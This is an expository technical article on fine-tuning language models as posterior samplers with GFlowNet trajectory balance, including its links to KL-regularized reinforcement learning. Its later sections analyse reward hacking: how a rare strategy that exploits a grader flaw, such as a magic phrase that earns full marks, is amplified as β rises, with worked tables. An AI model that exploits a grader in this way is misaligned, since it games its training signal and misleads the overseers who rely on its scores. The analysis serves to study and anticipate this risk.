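# Fine-tuning language models as posterior samplers: do their own samples amplify latent behaviors?

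## Fine-tuning a language model to sample from a posterior

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of general text and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. Most fine-tuning aims at one good answer per question. A smaller line of work instead trains the model to draw answers or explanations at random, each with a frequency set by a score. In the cases that started this work, the score follows from Bayes' rule. When an outcome has several possible explanations, the model should produce each one with the probability it has given that outcome. Statisticians call this set of probabilities the posterior.

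Such a model writes much of its own training text. It generates a candidate explanation, a scoring rule rates it, and the update makes that text more or less probable. Anything the model already tends to write can therefore be scored, and tendencies that score well can become more common.

### Scoring a text is easy, filling a gap is hard

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

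p(w1 w2 … wN) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × … × p(wN | w1 … wN−1)

If "The" has probability 0.1, "cat" has probability 0.02 after "The", and "slept" has probability 0.05 after "The cat", then "The cat slept" has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. With little computation, the model can continue any text by sampling one token at a time, and it can compute the probability of any finished text.

Writing toward a fixed ending is another matter. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, give the example of a three-sentence story. It begins "The cat was hungry." and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The model has to supply the middle, for instance "She ate a mouse." Call the beginning X, the middle Z and the ending Y. The posterior over middles is then

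p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum runs over every possible middle Z′. The numerator is easy: put a candidate between the two sentences and multiply the token probabilities. The sum underneath is the trouble. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 middles of exactly ten tokens, and nobody can score them all. The sum cancels out when one only wants to compare two candidates. It does not cancel when one wants to draw a sample from left to right, because the correct probability of the middle's first word, given both the beginning and the ending, depends on every way in which the middle could go on from that word. This is what "intractable" means here.

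Invented numbers make the calculation concrete. Suppose that only three middles existed:

| Middle Z | Probability after X alone | Probability of the ending after X and Z | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ate a mouse. | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 52.6% |
| She took a nap. | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.0012 | 31.6% |
| She cried at the door. | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 15.8% |

A model that continues a story from the beginning alone produces the mouse in one story out of ten, but given the ending as well, the mouse should appear in more than half. One could sample many middles from the beginning and keep those that fit the ending, but for most endings nearly all the samples would be discarded.

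Hu and colleagues treat reasoning as the same kind of problem. The question is X, the answer is Y, and the hidden middle Z is the chain of thought, the text that a model writes between the question and its answer. In one of their examples, X is a line from a film review, "A deeply moving storyline.", Y is the label "Subjective", and Z is the reason, that the review expresses personal feelings. The model can read a story's ending when it fills the gap, but it doesn't have the answer to a new question. So for reasoning tasks the researchers train a sampler that reads only X. They use known answers to score its chains during training, and afterwards the sampler has to write useful chains for questions it wasn't trained on.

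### Paying for the search in advance

Markov chain Monte Carlo is an older way to sample from a posterior whose normalizing sum can't be computed. It keeps a draft, proposes a change to it, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that needs only the ratio of the two versions' scores. If it runs long enough, it produces drafts with the right frequencies. Hu and colleagues note that good proposals are hard to find for text, and the procedure also has to start again for every new question. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) say that such methods require a great deal of computation at the time of use and are intractable for long sequences.

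Amortized inference shifts computation to training. It trains a single network to produce approximate posterior samples directly, so answering each later question takes no more computation than ordinary text generation. How closely the samples match the true posterior depends on how well the network was trained.

Hu and his co-authors train a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, for this purpose. A GFlowNet is a step-by-step sampler that learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Researchers first developed GFlowNets for scientific discovery, where a chemist would rather have many different promising molecules than repeated copies of one. The method suits text well because a language model already builds a sentence step by step. The reward here is an unnormalized probability, meaning that the weights have the right proportions but do not sum to one. A middle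 with twice the reward of another should turn up twice as often. For the story about the cat, the reward is p(XZY), which is easy to compute.

Two copies of the pretrained model take part. One stays frozen and supplies probabilities for the score; this is the reference model. The other begins as a copy of it and changes during training. Later work usually adds a score from outside, such as a check on whether a mathematical answer is right, and trains toward a target distribution of the form

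target(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is everything the model writes in response, p_ref is the reference model's probability and r is the outside score. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the score counts. At β = 0 the target is the reference model itself, and as β grows the target concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. The partition function Z(x) is the unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The literature also uses Z for the hidden explanation, but Z(x), with the prompt in brackets, is the constant. Bartoldson and colleagues write β for the temperature, so their β is the inverse of this one. The posterior over story middles is the special case where r is the logarithm of the ending's probability and β = 1. The formula then gives the reference model's probability of the middle times the probability of the ending,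 divided by Z(x).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, "reward" means r alone, but in the GFlowNet literature it often means the entire numerator, including the reference model's probability. A text can therefore have a large reward in the GFlowNet sense just because the reference model assigns it a very high probability.

A GFlowNet can learn from on-policy samples, which are drawn from the model as it currently is, and from off-policy samples, which come from any other source. Hu and colleagues mix sequences from the current model, from the same model at an altered sampling temperature, and from a replay buffer, which stores earlier or supplied sequences. In principle, any source that gives every sequence some chance of being drawn will work, because a model with enough capacity reaches zero loss on every sequence at once when it matches the target distribution exactly. Off-policy samples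 can still be the model's own writing, since a replay buffer may hold human demonstrations or only sequences that the same model wrote earlier.

### Imitating, maximizing, matching

Hu and colleagues distinguish this method from its two main alternatives with a small task, in which they ask a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Pretrained models do this badly and heavily favor some numbers. Newer models still have this problem. *Sample What You Say* (2026) summarizes work from the same year which found that instruction-tuned models collapse to a single answer when a user asks for a random draw, even though they can describe the requested distribution correctly.

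Supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, raises the probability of texts that somebody has chosen. This would work well for the random numbers, because a conventional program can generate a few thousand uniform numbers to train on. But the method needs samples from the target distribution, and those samples are missing for the story and the reasoning problem. One human-written middle per story provides one good answer but little information about how probable the other good answers are.

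Reward maximization does not need examples. The model generates outputs, each output is scored, and training raises the average score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithms for language models, work this way. If every valid number earns the same reward, the model learns only to write valid numbers. A model that always answers 7 gets the highest possible average reward, and so does one that spreads its answers evenly over the valid numbers, so on average training does not move the model from the first behavior toward the second. When scores differ, the ideal solution puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Bartoldson and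 colleagues point out that the ideal solution of the penalized problem is exactly the target distribution given above. With this penalty, maximizing and matching have the same ideal solution but differ in the loss used to reach it and the samples that loss can train on.

Distribution matching makes each number's reward proportional to its desired probability, and the loss penalizes any difference between that probability and the model's. In Hu and colleagues' random-number task, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001. They acknowledge that imitation would also have worked for this task. Matching is worthwhile when one can score a text but cannot obtain samples from the target distribution, as in the story and chain-of-thought tasks.

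### From short stories to reasoning models

The idea of training a text generator to match a target distribution predates GFlowNet fine-tuning. *MaD-RL* (2026) cites work from 2022 that distinguished this approach from maximizing expected reward and used it to limit forgetting during fine-tuning. The GFlowNet version dates from October 2023, and the paper by Hu and colleagues appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and wrote short texts.

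Others then used the method in larger systems. Bartoldson's group in 2025 had many machines generate text while another trained. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied distribution matching to long mathematical and programming solutions, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, reached 235 billion parameters after replacing a learned partition function with an estimate from each batch of samples. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, use the same machinery to search for good prompts, and list other uses such as finding inputs that make another model misbehave. Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system, also has a component of this kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that FlowRL is still prone to settling on a few solutions.

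### Latent strategies, mode collapse and reward exploitation

A latent strategy is a way of answering that the reference model already produces with some probability, possibly a tiny one. Working out a sum step by step is one strategy, and guessing a number and then writing a justification for it is another. A strategy's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that follow it. If a strategy has probability one in ten thousand, a user who draws ten answers has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it, while a training run that draws a million answers will produce it about a hundred times. The amplification factor is the strategy's probability after fine-tuning divided by its probability under the reference model. In the table above, a perfect sampler would amplify the mouse by a factor of 5.3 and reduce the crying at the door to about a quarter of its original probability.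 A latent strategy can be good or bad, and the purpose of training is often to amplify sound reasoning that the model rarely produces.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's samples concentrate on a few outputs even though the target distribution gives weight to many. (A mode is a peak of a distribution.) *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how it commonly arises when training on expected reward alone concentrates probability on a small set of high-scoring responses and suppresses others of similar quality. Repetitive samples alone don't establish mode collapse, because with a high β the target itself may have a single sharp peak, and a model that repeats itself is then matching the target as intended.

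Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means scoring highly in a way the designer did not intend, whether or not the outputs are varied. If a grader gives full marks to any answer containing the words "as verified above", a sampler that faithfully matches this target will put the phrase into thousands of different answers. Those answers will score well on measures of diversity while still exploiting the reward.

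A model can also collapse onto a few outputs when nothing is wrong with the score. In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) had a model write arithmetic expressions equal to 24, and in one setting it produced only about five different ones, all correct. Inspecting single answers would not have revealed the problem because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes of mode collapse in general, each collapsed output is good on the measured dimension. Collapse can be found by comparing many samples with the target, while finding exploitation involves comparing the target with what its designer wanted.

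The difference affects whether diverse sampling can help prevent reward hacking, as Hu and colleagues hope. It may well help where a maximizer would settle on a single flawed answer with high reward. But if the target distribution gives flawed answers some probability, a perfect sampler will produce them with exactly that probability.

Either failure can start from something the reference model already did. For example, a model can come to write "as verified above" more often without being taught the phrase, as long as it already writes it occasionally and the phrase raises the score. Supplied examples can introduce new strategies, but a model that trains on its own text draws mainly on what it already does. This raises the question of which existing tendencies grow under such training.

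## How one sampled answer changes the model

A tendency grows or shrinks through many small training steps. In each step, the model samples an answer to a prompt, and the scoring rule and the frozen reference model rate that answer. The training program then compares the answer's probability under the model with its probability under the target distribution, and changes the model's parameters slightly to narrow the gap.

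### The residual and the update

The usual measure of this gap is the trajectory balance loss, which *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced for GFlowNets in general. A trajectory is the series of steps that builds an object, and here the steps are the tokens of an answer. For one prompt, the loss on an answer y is

loss(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log p_ref(y) − β r(y))²

Here π(y) is the probability of the whole answer under the model being trained. The other terms come from the target distribution: p_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model, r(y) is the outside score, β is the weight on that score, and Z is the partition function, which is the same for all answers to the prompt.

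By definition, log target(y) = log p_ref(y) + β r(y) − log Z, so the expression in brackets equals log π(y) − log target(y). This difference is the residual, δ(y). It is zero when the model gives the answer its target probability, about −0.69 when the model gives it half that probability, and about +0.69 when the model gives it twice as much. GFlowNets that build molecules need one more term because the same molecule can be built in several orders. Text written from left to right has only one order, so the term disappears, as Fawkes and Hartford (2026) point out in *f-Trajectory Balance*.

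The story about the hungry cat shows what the residuals look like at the start of training, when the model is still a copy of the reference model:

| Middle | Model at the start | Target | Residual δ | Effect of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ate a mouse. | 10% | 52.6% | −1.66 | strong push up |
| She took a nap. | 30% | 31.6% | −0.05 | slight push up |
| She cried at the door. | 60% | 15.8% | +1.34 | strong push down |

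To find the update, take the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move for the loss to rise fastest. Only π(y) depends on the parameters, if one treats log Z as a fixed number, so

∇loss(y) = 2 × δ(y) × ∇log π(y)

Training raises the probability of the sampled answer when the residual is negative and lowers it when the residual is positive. The change grows with the size of the residual.

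Suppose the model were just one adjustable number per middle, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those numbers, and the learning rate were 0.1. A single draw of the mouse would raise its probability from 10% to 15%. Crying at the door would fall from 60% to about 55%, and the nap would hardly change. The mouse's residual would shrink from −1.66 to −1.25, so the next draw of the mouse would change the numbers less.

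A real language model uses the same parameters to produce all of its texts, rather than having a separate number for every answer, so an update that makes one step-by-step solution more likely will usually make similar solutions more likely too. Updates on single texts can therefore add up to a change in how often the model uses a whole strategy.

### Where the push stops

As long as log Z is correct, drawing an answer raises its probability if that probability is below its target value and lowers it if it is above. At the target value, the residual is zero, so the draw has no effect. If the mouse's probability reached 80%, each further draw of the mouse would make it less likely.

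Reward maximization with no penalty for leaving the reference model instead uses the update (r(y) − b) × ∇log π(y), where b is a baseline, usually the average reward. The answer's current probability affects the multiplier r(y) − b only through that average. In the cat story, suppose the model already matches the target, so all three residuals are zero. The reward for a middle is the logarithm of the ending's probability. The mouse's reward is then still 0.98 above the average, so reward maximization keeps raising the mouse's probability. The multiplier shrinks to zero only as that probability approaches 100%, because the average reward then approaches the mouse's own reward.

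Trajectory balance responds to differences in score, and equal scores leave the model where it started. If every answer earns the same reward, the factor exp(β r) is the same for all of them and cancels against Z, and the target is simply the reference model. Whatever the reference model was inclined to write, it remains inclined to write. (Hu's random-number task came out uniform because its target did not contain the reference model's probabilities.)

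The stopping point keeps an answer from overshooting its target probability, but it doesn't limit how high that target is. A large β can put the target close to one.

### The same average step as penalized reinforcement learning

Minimizing a KL divergence has the same stopping point as GFlowNet training, at least when the model trains on fresh samples of its own. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) proved in *GFlowNets and variational inference* that the expected trajectory balance gradient is then exactly twice the gradient of a KL divergence.

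The KL divergence from the model to the target is the average residual over the model's own answers:

KL(π ‖ target) = Σ π(y) δ(y)

When the parameters change, both factors change, so the gradient has two parts:

∇KL = Σ δ(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇δ(y)

In the second part, ∇δ(y) equals ∇log π(y), which is ∇π(y) divided by π(y). The second part is therefore the sum of ∇π(y) over all answers. Probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero, and this part vanishes. In the first part, ∇π(y) can be written as π(y) × ∇log π(y), which leaves

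∇KL = average over y drawn from π of [δ(y) ∇log π(y)]

The trajectory balance gradient for a single answer was 2 × δ(y) × ∇log π(y). Averaged over on-policy samples, it is 2 × ∇KL.

One more line connects this to reinforcement learning. Written out, the objective with the KL penalty is

J = average of r(y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ p_ref)

Multiplying J by β and substituting the definition of the residual gives β × J = log Z − KL(π ‖ target). Because log Z does not depend on the model being trained, raising J is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence to the target. An on-policy trajectory balance step is, on average, an ordinary policy-gradient step on J, scaled by 2β. The average update becomes zero at the target because the penalty on each answer grows as its probability rises above the reference model's. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) later extended the equality of gradients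 from discrete objects to more general spaces.

The equality requires the program to hold the samples fixed while it differentiates the squared residual. Standard software does this, but the same practice has caused errors in KL penalties. Fawkes and Hartford cite work from 2025 which found that many open-source programs computed the penalty's gradient by differentiating the log-ratio of the two models on sampled answers. The expected value of that gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. Squaring the log-ratio before differentiating gives the right gradient on average, even though the squared value is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

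Given this result, on-policy GFlowNet fine-tuning has no more built-in protection against amplifying latent behaviors than KL-regularized reinforcement learning does, and evidence about how one of them amplifies a strategy is relevant to the other. They also share a weakness. The KL divergence in this direction averages over the model's own answers, so a model that ignores part of the target can still score fairly well. Bartoldson and colleagues describe minimizing this divergence as susceptible to mode collapse, partly for this reason.

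The squared loss is also only one option. Fawkes and Hartford show that each suitable loss on the residual corresponds to a different divergence. With on-policy samples, the expected gradient is the gradient of that divergence, and the minimum stays at the target. In the cat story, half the squared loss pushes the mouse up with a factor of 1.66 and crying at the door down with a factor of 1.34. The loss for the KL divergence in the other direction, from target to model, changes these factors to 4.26 and 0.74, which strongly favors answers the model gives too rarely. The loss for the Pearson divergence gives 0.81 and 2.80, so it mostly reduces answers that are too common. On a small grid with four separate high-reward regions, training with the losses that favor overly rare answers found all four regions sooner than training with trajectory balance, while training with the Pearson loss got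 stuck in the first region it found. Fawkes and Hartford report the same trade-off between variety and reward for language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematical questions.

### What log Z contributes

Nobody can compute log Z for a real prompt, but with on-policy samples this turns out to matter less than one would expect. Suppose that the program uses a value that is wrong by some constant c. Every residual is then wrong by c, and the average gradient gains the term

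2c × average of ∇log π(y) = 2c × Σ ∇π(y) = 0

This is the same sum of changes that vanished above. The expected on-policy gradient doesn't depend on the value of log Z at all.

Single updates do depend on the value used for log Z. If it is too high by 2, the residuals in the cat story become 0.34, 1.95 and 3.34. Drawing the mouse now lowers its probability, although the mouse is far below its target. Drawing either of the other middles pushes that middle down harder, which gives probability back to the mouse. Over many draws, the net movement is the same as with the correct value, but the individual updates are larger and partly cancel each other, so training needs more samples to move the model in the right direction.

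In reinforcement learning, a baseline is a number that shifts all scores without changing the average gradient, and it is used to reduce this kind of noise. Whitammer and colleagues show that if the program treats log Z as one more adjustable number and trains it with the same loss, the arithmetic is exactly that of a baseline kept as a running average. Near the optimum, all the residuals are close to zero, so each sample leaves the model almost unchanged. *Trajectory balance* shows that its gradient estimate is less noisy there than that of the plain policy-gradient method.

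Many language-model systems replace the adjustable number with an estimate of log Z, which they get by averaging β r(y) + log p_ref(y) − log π(y) over a group of answers to the same prompt. Once the model matches the target, every answer gives log Z. Before that, the average is below log Z by the remaining KL divergence; in the cat story it starts at −6.19, when the true value is −5.57. With this estimate, a sampled answer becomes more likely when its residual is below its group's average, which is slightly different from the answer being below its target. Bartoldson et al. drew about 20 answers per question, where comparable methods drew 4, to reduce noise in the gradient.

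Moonshot AI's language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with another variant that Fawkes and Hartford describe. It replaces log Z with the group's mean reward and uses the model that generated the answers as the reference. The second choice changes where training stops. If each round fully reached its target and the resulting model became the next reference, the tilt toward high reward would compound, and k rounds at β would have the same effect as one round at k × β.

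### The random-noise test

FlowRL instead trained a small three-layer network, alongside the language model, to predict log Z from the prompt. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether this network contributed anything. They replaced its output with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to resemble the network's real outputs. A 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 36.19% accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 35.61% with the learned network.

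They conclude that the learned value carried little useful information and that FlowRL's gains can't come from its normalization. The derivation above predicts much the same outcome, because random noise that is independent of the answers is a wrong log Z, which cancels on average if the samples are close to on-policy. So the test doesn't show that the training target was unimportant. The averages are also nearly tied only overall, and scores on single benchmarks differ by several points. The noisy version scored 62.66% against 54.53% on one set of competition problems, and 26.29% against 31.41% on another benchmark.

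The larger complaint was that training was unstable. In a public training log from FlowRL's developers, the size of the gradient exceeded 10^6 in 55 of 421 steps, while it never went above about 6 for GRPO or Liu's own method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the learned network, which starts from random parameters and has only a few hundred steps to learn a difficult quantity, while the language model trained alongside it needs only small adjustments. Outputs with a standard deviation of 1 would not by themselves produce gradients that large, so rare extreme outputs or some other part of the system may also have contributed.

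GFlowRL instead estimates log Z with an average over the group of sampled answers and lets no gradient flow through it. It also reweights samples to correct for the lag between the model that generated them and the model being trained, and it limits extreme residuals. In the same comparison, its average accuracy was 40.92%, against 35.63% for FlowRL and 32.48% for GRPO. Without the limit on residuals, GFlowRL reached 37.02%, so most of its lead over FlowRL depended on that limit. The new estimate of log Z made training simpler but, judging by these figures, contributed little to the improvement in accuracy.

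Liu and colleagues also prove that if their basic loss reaches zero in a self-consistent way, the model samples from the target distribution. They add that this describes the desired end point and does not guarantee that training with finite batches will reach it. Training could end far from that point, and their largest model trained for only 30 steps. Residuals are also computed only on answers the model draws. Suppose the cat model had almost stopped producing the mouse and wrote the nap and the crying in the correct ratio of two to one. With log Z estimated from samples of only those two answers, every observed residual would be zero, and training would stop changing the model even though the mouse makes up more than half of the target.

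### Where the equivalence ends

The derivation averaged over answers from the current model, and it used the plain squared residual. Practical systems often change one or both.

The most common change is to train on off-policy samples, for instance from a replay buffer. The average is then over the distribution of that source instead of the current model's, so the trajectory balance gradient is no longer the gradient of the KL divergence. The target distribution still minimizes the loss if the source can produce every answer. To follow the KL gradient with these samples, a method has to weight each one by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the source. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that these weights usually make the gradient very noisy, and that trajectory balance doesn't need them.

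Whitammer and colleagues measured the difference on a problem with a known answer. The task was to infer which of a few variables depend directly on which others, given 100 observations. With five variables there are about 29,000 possible graphs, few enough to compute the true posterior exactly. The table gives the distance between the learned distribution and the true one, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

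| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| KL divergence, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| KL divergence, off-policy with weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |

The two methods perform almost identically on-policy, as the proof predicts, but very differently off-policy. The best results by a wide margin come from trajectory balance with samples that explore beyond what the model currently tends to produce. The experiments use small graphs rather than text, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but they show that the choice of samples can matter more than the choice between the two objectives.

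Log Z also matters again in off-policy training, because the sum that canceled it ran over the model's own distribution. If the program trains on a stored set of answers and its log Z is too low, it pushes all of them above their target probabilities, taking probability from answers outside the set.

Length normalization is another departure. The magnitude of an answer's log-probability grows with its number of tokens, so a long solution can dominate the loss. GFlowRL therefore divides log π(y) − log p_ref(y) by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues show that if all answers have L tokens, the model's target keeps its form, but its inverse temperature is L × β instead of β. If lengths vary, the target also depends on length in a way that no single constant can correct. They call this bias mild because the answers to one question tend to have similar lengths. Similar lengths don't remove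 the factor L, however. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the inverse temperature at the end point of training is 1,000 times the nominal value, though short training runs will stop well before reaching that point.

Dividing by length also stops log Z from canceling, because it scales each sample's gradient by 1/length. The average of ∇log π(y)/length is the gradient of the average inverse length, which is generally not zero. Overestimating log Z therefore pushes the model toward longer answers, and underestimating it pushes the model toward shorter ones, regardless of their quality.

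Clipping affects how the model approaches the target distribution more than it affects the target itself. GFlowRL replaces any residual outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. At the target, all residuals are zero, so clipping has no effect. Far from the target, an answer that is extremely rare compared with its target probability gets no stronger push than one that is moderately rare. The range is asymmetric, and Liu and colleagues say it leaves more room to raise probabilities than to lower them. The printed formula does the opposite, because negative residuals raise probabilities and have the tighter bound. If the code follows the printed formula, clipping slows the growth of rare, high-scoring answers and leaves more room to reduce the probability of common ones.

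### Feedback inside the answer

Trajectory balance computes one residual for the whole answer, so it scales the update for every token by the same factor. If a solution contains nine correct steps and one mistake, all ten get that factor. Identifying the wrong step requires comparing many sampled solutions.

Subtrajectory balance compares parts of the same answer. *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022) developed its general form, in which the model also learns a flow for every partial object. For text, the flow of a beginning is the total target weight, before division by Z, of all answers that start that way. The flow after "She ate", times the probability of continuing with "a mouse", should equal the flow after "She ate a mouse". The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over many stretches of the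 text. A parameter λ sets how much each stretch counts. As λ approaches zero, only single steps count, and as it grows without limit, only the full answer counts, which makes the loss the same as trajectory balance.

Hu and colleagues simplified this for language models. Any beginning of a text could also be its end, if the model stopped there, so they give every beginning the reward that it would earn as a finished text. The learned flow then becomes unnecessary. Write R_i for the reward of stopping after i tokens and R_j for the reward of stopping later, after j tokens. Once the first i tokens are in place, the model should satisfy

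P(stop now) / P(write tokens i+1 to j, then stop) = R_i / R_j

Suppose that "She ate" earns a reward of 0.0005 as a complete middle and "She ate a mouse" earns 0.0020. After "She ate", the model should be four times as likely to add "a mouse" and stop as to stop immediately. The loss compares the model's ratio with the reward ratio for every pair of positions and sums the squared differences between their logarithms. An answer of ten tokens gives 55 comparisons instead of one. Each comparison involves only the tokens between its two positions and the two decisions to stop, so a bad stretch of text affects its own tokens more directly. The loss doesn't include Z because it cancels from the ratio.

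Subtrajectory balance was already familiar in reinforcement learning as a rule called path consistency. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a system both for high scores and for keeping its choices random. In its optimal solution, the value of a position is the logarithm of a sum over everything that could follow. The values at the two ends of any stretch must then differ by the rewards along the stretch minus the log-probabilities of the choices made. This is path consistency, and a method from 2017 trains a model by penalizing violations of it. If the value is the logarithm of the flow, and the only reward is the logarithm of the GFlowNet reward, given at the end, path consistency becomes subtrajectory balance. Hu and colleagues state this equivalence for sequence generation. Whitammer's group extended the on-policy result to these stretches. The expected gradient is again twice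 that of a KL divergence, provided that the samples start from each position in proportion to its estimated flow.

Learning the flow and the model together is difficult because each must adjust to the other as both change. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) separates the two tasks. It uses a similar balance condition over stretches of a trajectory only to estimate how good each partial object is under the current model, then uses those estimates to update the model with a policy-based method.

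How much the denser feedback helps depends on the rewards for unfinished text. In the story task, these are easy to get because the reference model can compute the probability of the ending after any beginning. But a grader that checks only the final result of a calculation gives every unfinished derivation zero, so the extra comparisons add little information about which steps were sound. Bartoldson's system and GFlowRL both score whole answers. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting gradients can be very noisy and suggest learning from partial answers as a remedy.

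## How strongly the target favors a rare strategy

A model that matched its target distribution exactly could still use some latent strategies far more often than the reference model does, because the target gives them more weight. Better optimization can't remove this part of the amplification, which depends only on the rewards, β and the form of the target.

### The amplification factor

Dividing an answer's target probability by its reference probability gives its amplification factor:

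target(y) / p_ref(y) = exp(β r(y)) / Z

Z, the sum of p_ref(y) × exp(β r(y)) over all answers, is the average of exp(β r) over answers sampled from the reference model. An answer becomes more common if its exp(β r) is above this average and less common if it is below. Two answers with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, exp(β r)/Z, even if the reference model writes one half the time and the other once in a million draws.

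For a whole strategy, the factor is the average of exp(β r) over the reference model's answers that follow the strategy, again divided by Z. The average depends mostly on the best scores. At β = 10, it is about 148 for a strategy that always earns 0.5. It is about 11,000 for one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the mean reward is the same. The target therefore favors a strategy with occasional top scores over one with consistently middling scores.

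### An exploit that starts at one in a thousand

As a made-up example, suppose the reference model uses one of three strategies on a task. The ordinary strategy does the work competently, has probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 0.5. A failing strategy has probability 0.099 and earns 0. A third strategy, the exploit, uses a flaw in the grader, has probability 0.001 and earns 1.

At β = 10 the three values of exp(β r) are 148.4, 1 and 22,026. Weighting them by the reference probabilities gives Z = 133.6 + 0.1 + 22.0 = 155.7. The target therefore multiplies the exploit's reference probability by 22,026 / 155.7, or about 141, raising it from 0.1% to 14%.

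| β | Ordinary | Failing | Exploit | Exploit's amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 97.8% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 13 |
| 10 | 85.8% | 0.06% | 14.1% | 141 |
| 13.6 | 50% | 0.006% | 50% | 500 |
| 20 | 3.9% | 0.00002% | 96.1% | 961 |

At β = 5 the result looks like successful training. Most failures disappear, the ordinary strategy becomes more common, and only one answer in 75 is an exploit. At β = 20 almost every answer is an exploit. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.45 at β = 0 to 0.98 at β = 20, so someone watching only the reward curve would have no warning of the exploits.

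The ratio of the exploit to the ordinary strategy in the target is

(0.001 / 0.9) × exp(β × (1 − 0.5))

and it reaches one at β = ln(900) / 0.5, or about 13.6. The exploit's rarity enters this formula only through a logarithm, so it offers limited protection. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million would overtake the ordinary strategy at β = 27.4, only about twice as high.

The effective β can also be higher than the nominal one. If each round of training uses the previous round's final model as its reference, three rounds at β = 5 give the exploit 67% of the target instead of 1.3%. With GFlowRL's length normalization and 1,000-token answers, a nominal β of 0.0136 would be enough to make the exploit as likely as the ordinary strategy at the end point of training.

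The first updates already point in this direction. The model starts as a copy of the reference model, so each residual is log Z − β r, the negative logarithm of the amplification factor. At β = 10 the residuals are about +0.05 for the ordinary strategy, +5.0 for the failing one and −5.0 for the exploit. Sampling the ordinary strategy therefore hardly changes its probability. The exploit gets a strong upward push, three times the one the mouse received in the cat story, but only if the model samples it.

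### When the grader only says pass or fail

Many graders for mathematics and code return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the target for this case. If the reference model passes with probability A, then Z = (1 − A) + A × exp(β), and every passing answer has the same amplification factor, which can't exceed 1/A. As β grows, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model restricted to its passing answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

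A pass-or-fail grader limits how much the target favors the exploit, as long as honest work also passes. If both the ordinary strategy and the exploit earned 1, the target could multiply the exploit's share by at most 1/0.901, or 1.11, at any β. The limit is much looser on a hard problem. If only one ordinary answer in a hundred passes, honest passes make up 0.9% of the reference model's answers and exploits 0.1%, so the exploit can rise to 10% of the target. If no honest answer passes, it can rise to nearly 100%. This kind of grader therefore amplifies exploits most on problems that the model can't solve honestly.

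The same β also has different effects on different problems. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of the target's answers to pass, β (which he writes as λ) must be about 4.4 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 2.2 if it passes half the time. He suggests choosing the desired pass rate and deriving β from it, which requires an estimate of the reference model's pass rate.

### Rewards made of likelihoods

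For filling a gap in a story, Hu and colleagues use the joint likelihood p(XZY) as the reward, where Z is now the hidden middle. The amplification factor of a middle is then

p(Y | X, Z) / p(Y | X)

The factor for a middle is the probability of the ending after that middle, divided by its probability after the beginning alone. If one middle makes the ending twice as likely as another does, its factor is twice as large. Suppose the ordinary strategy leads to the known ending with probability 0.5, the failing one never does, and the exploit always does. The exploit's share would then grow only from 0.1% to 0.22%.

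The protection is weaker when the ending is improbable. If ordinary middles lead to the ending once in 10,000 times, and the exploit is a middle that states the ending and so makes it nearly certain, the exploit makes up 92% of the target. Ratios of this size are plausible because the probability of a full sentence is the product of many token probabilities and is usually tiny. This reward has no β that a developer could lower, unless they add an exponent.

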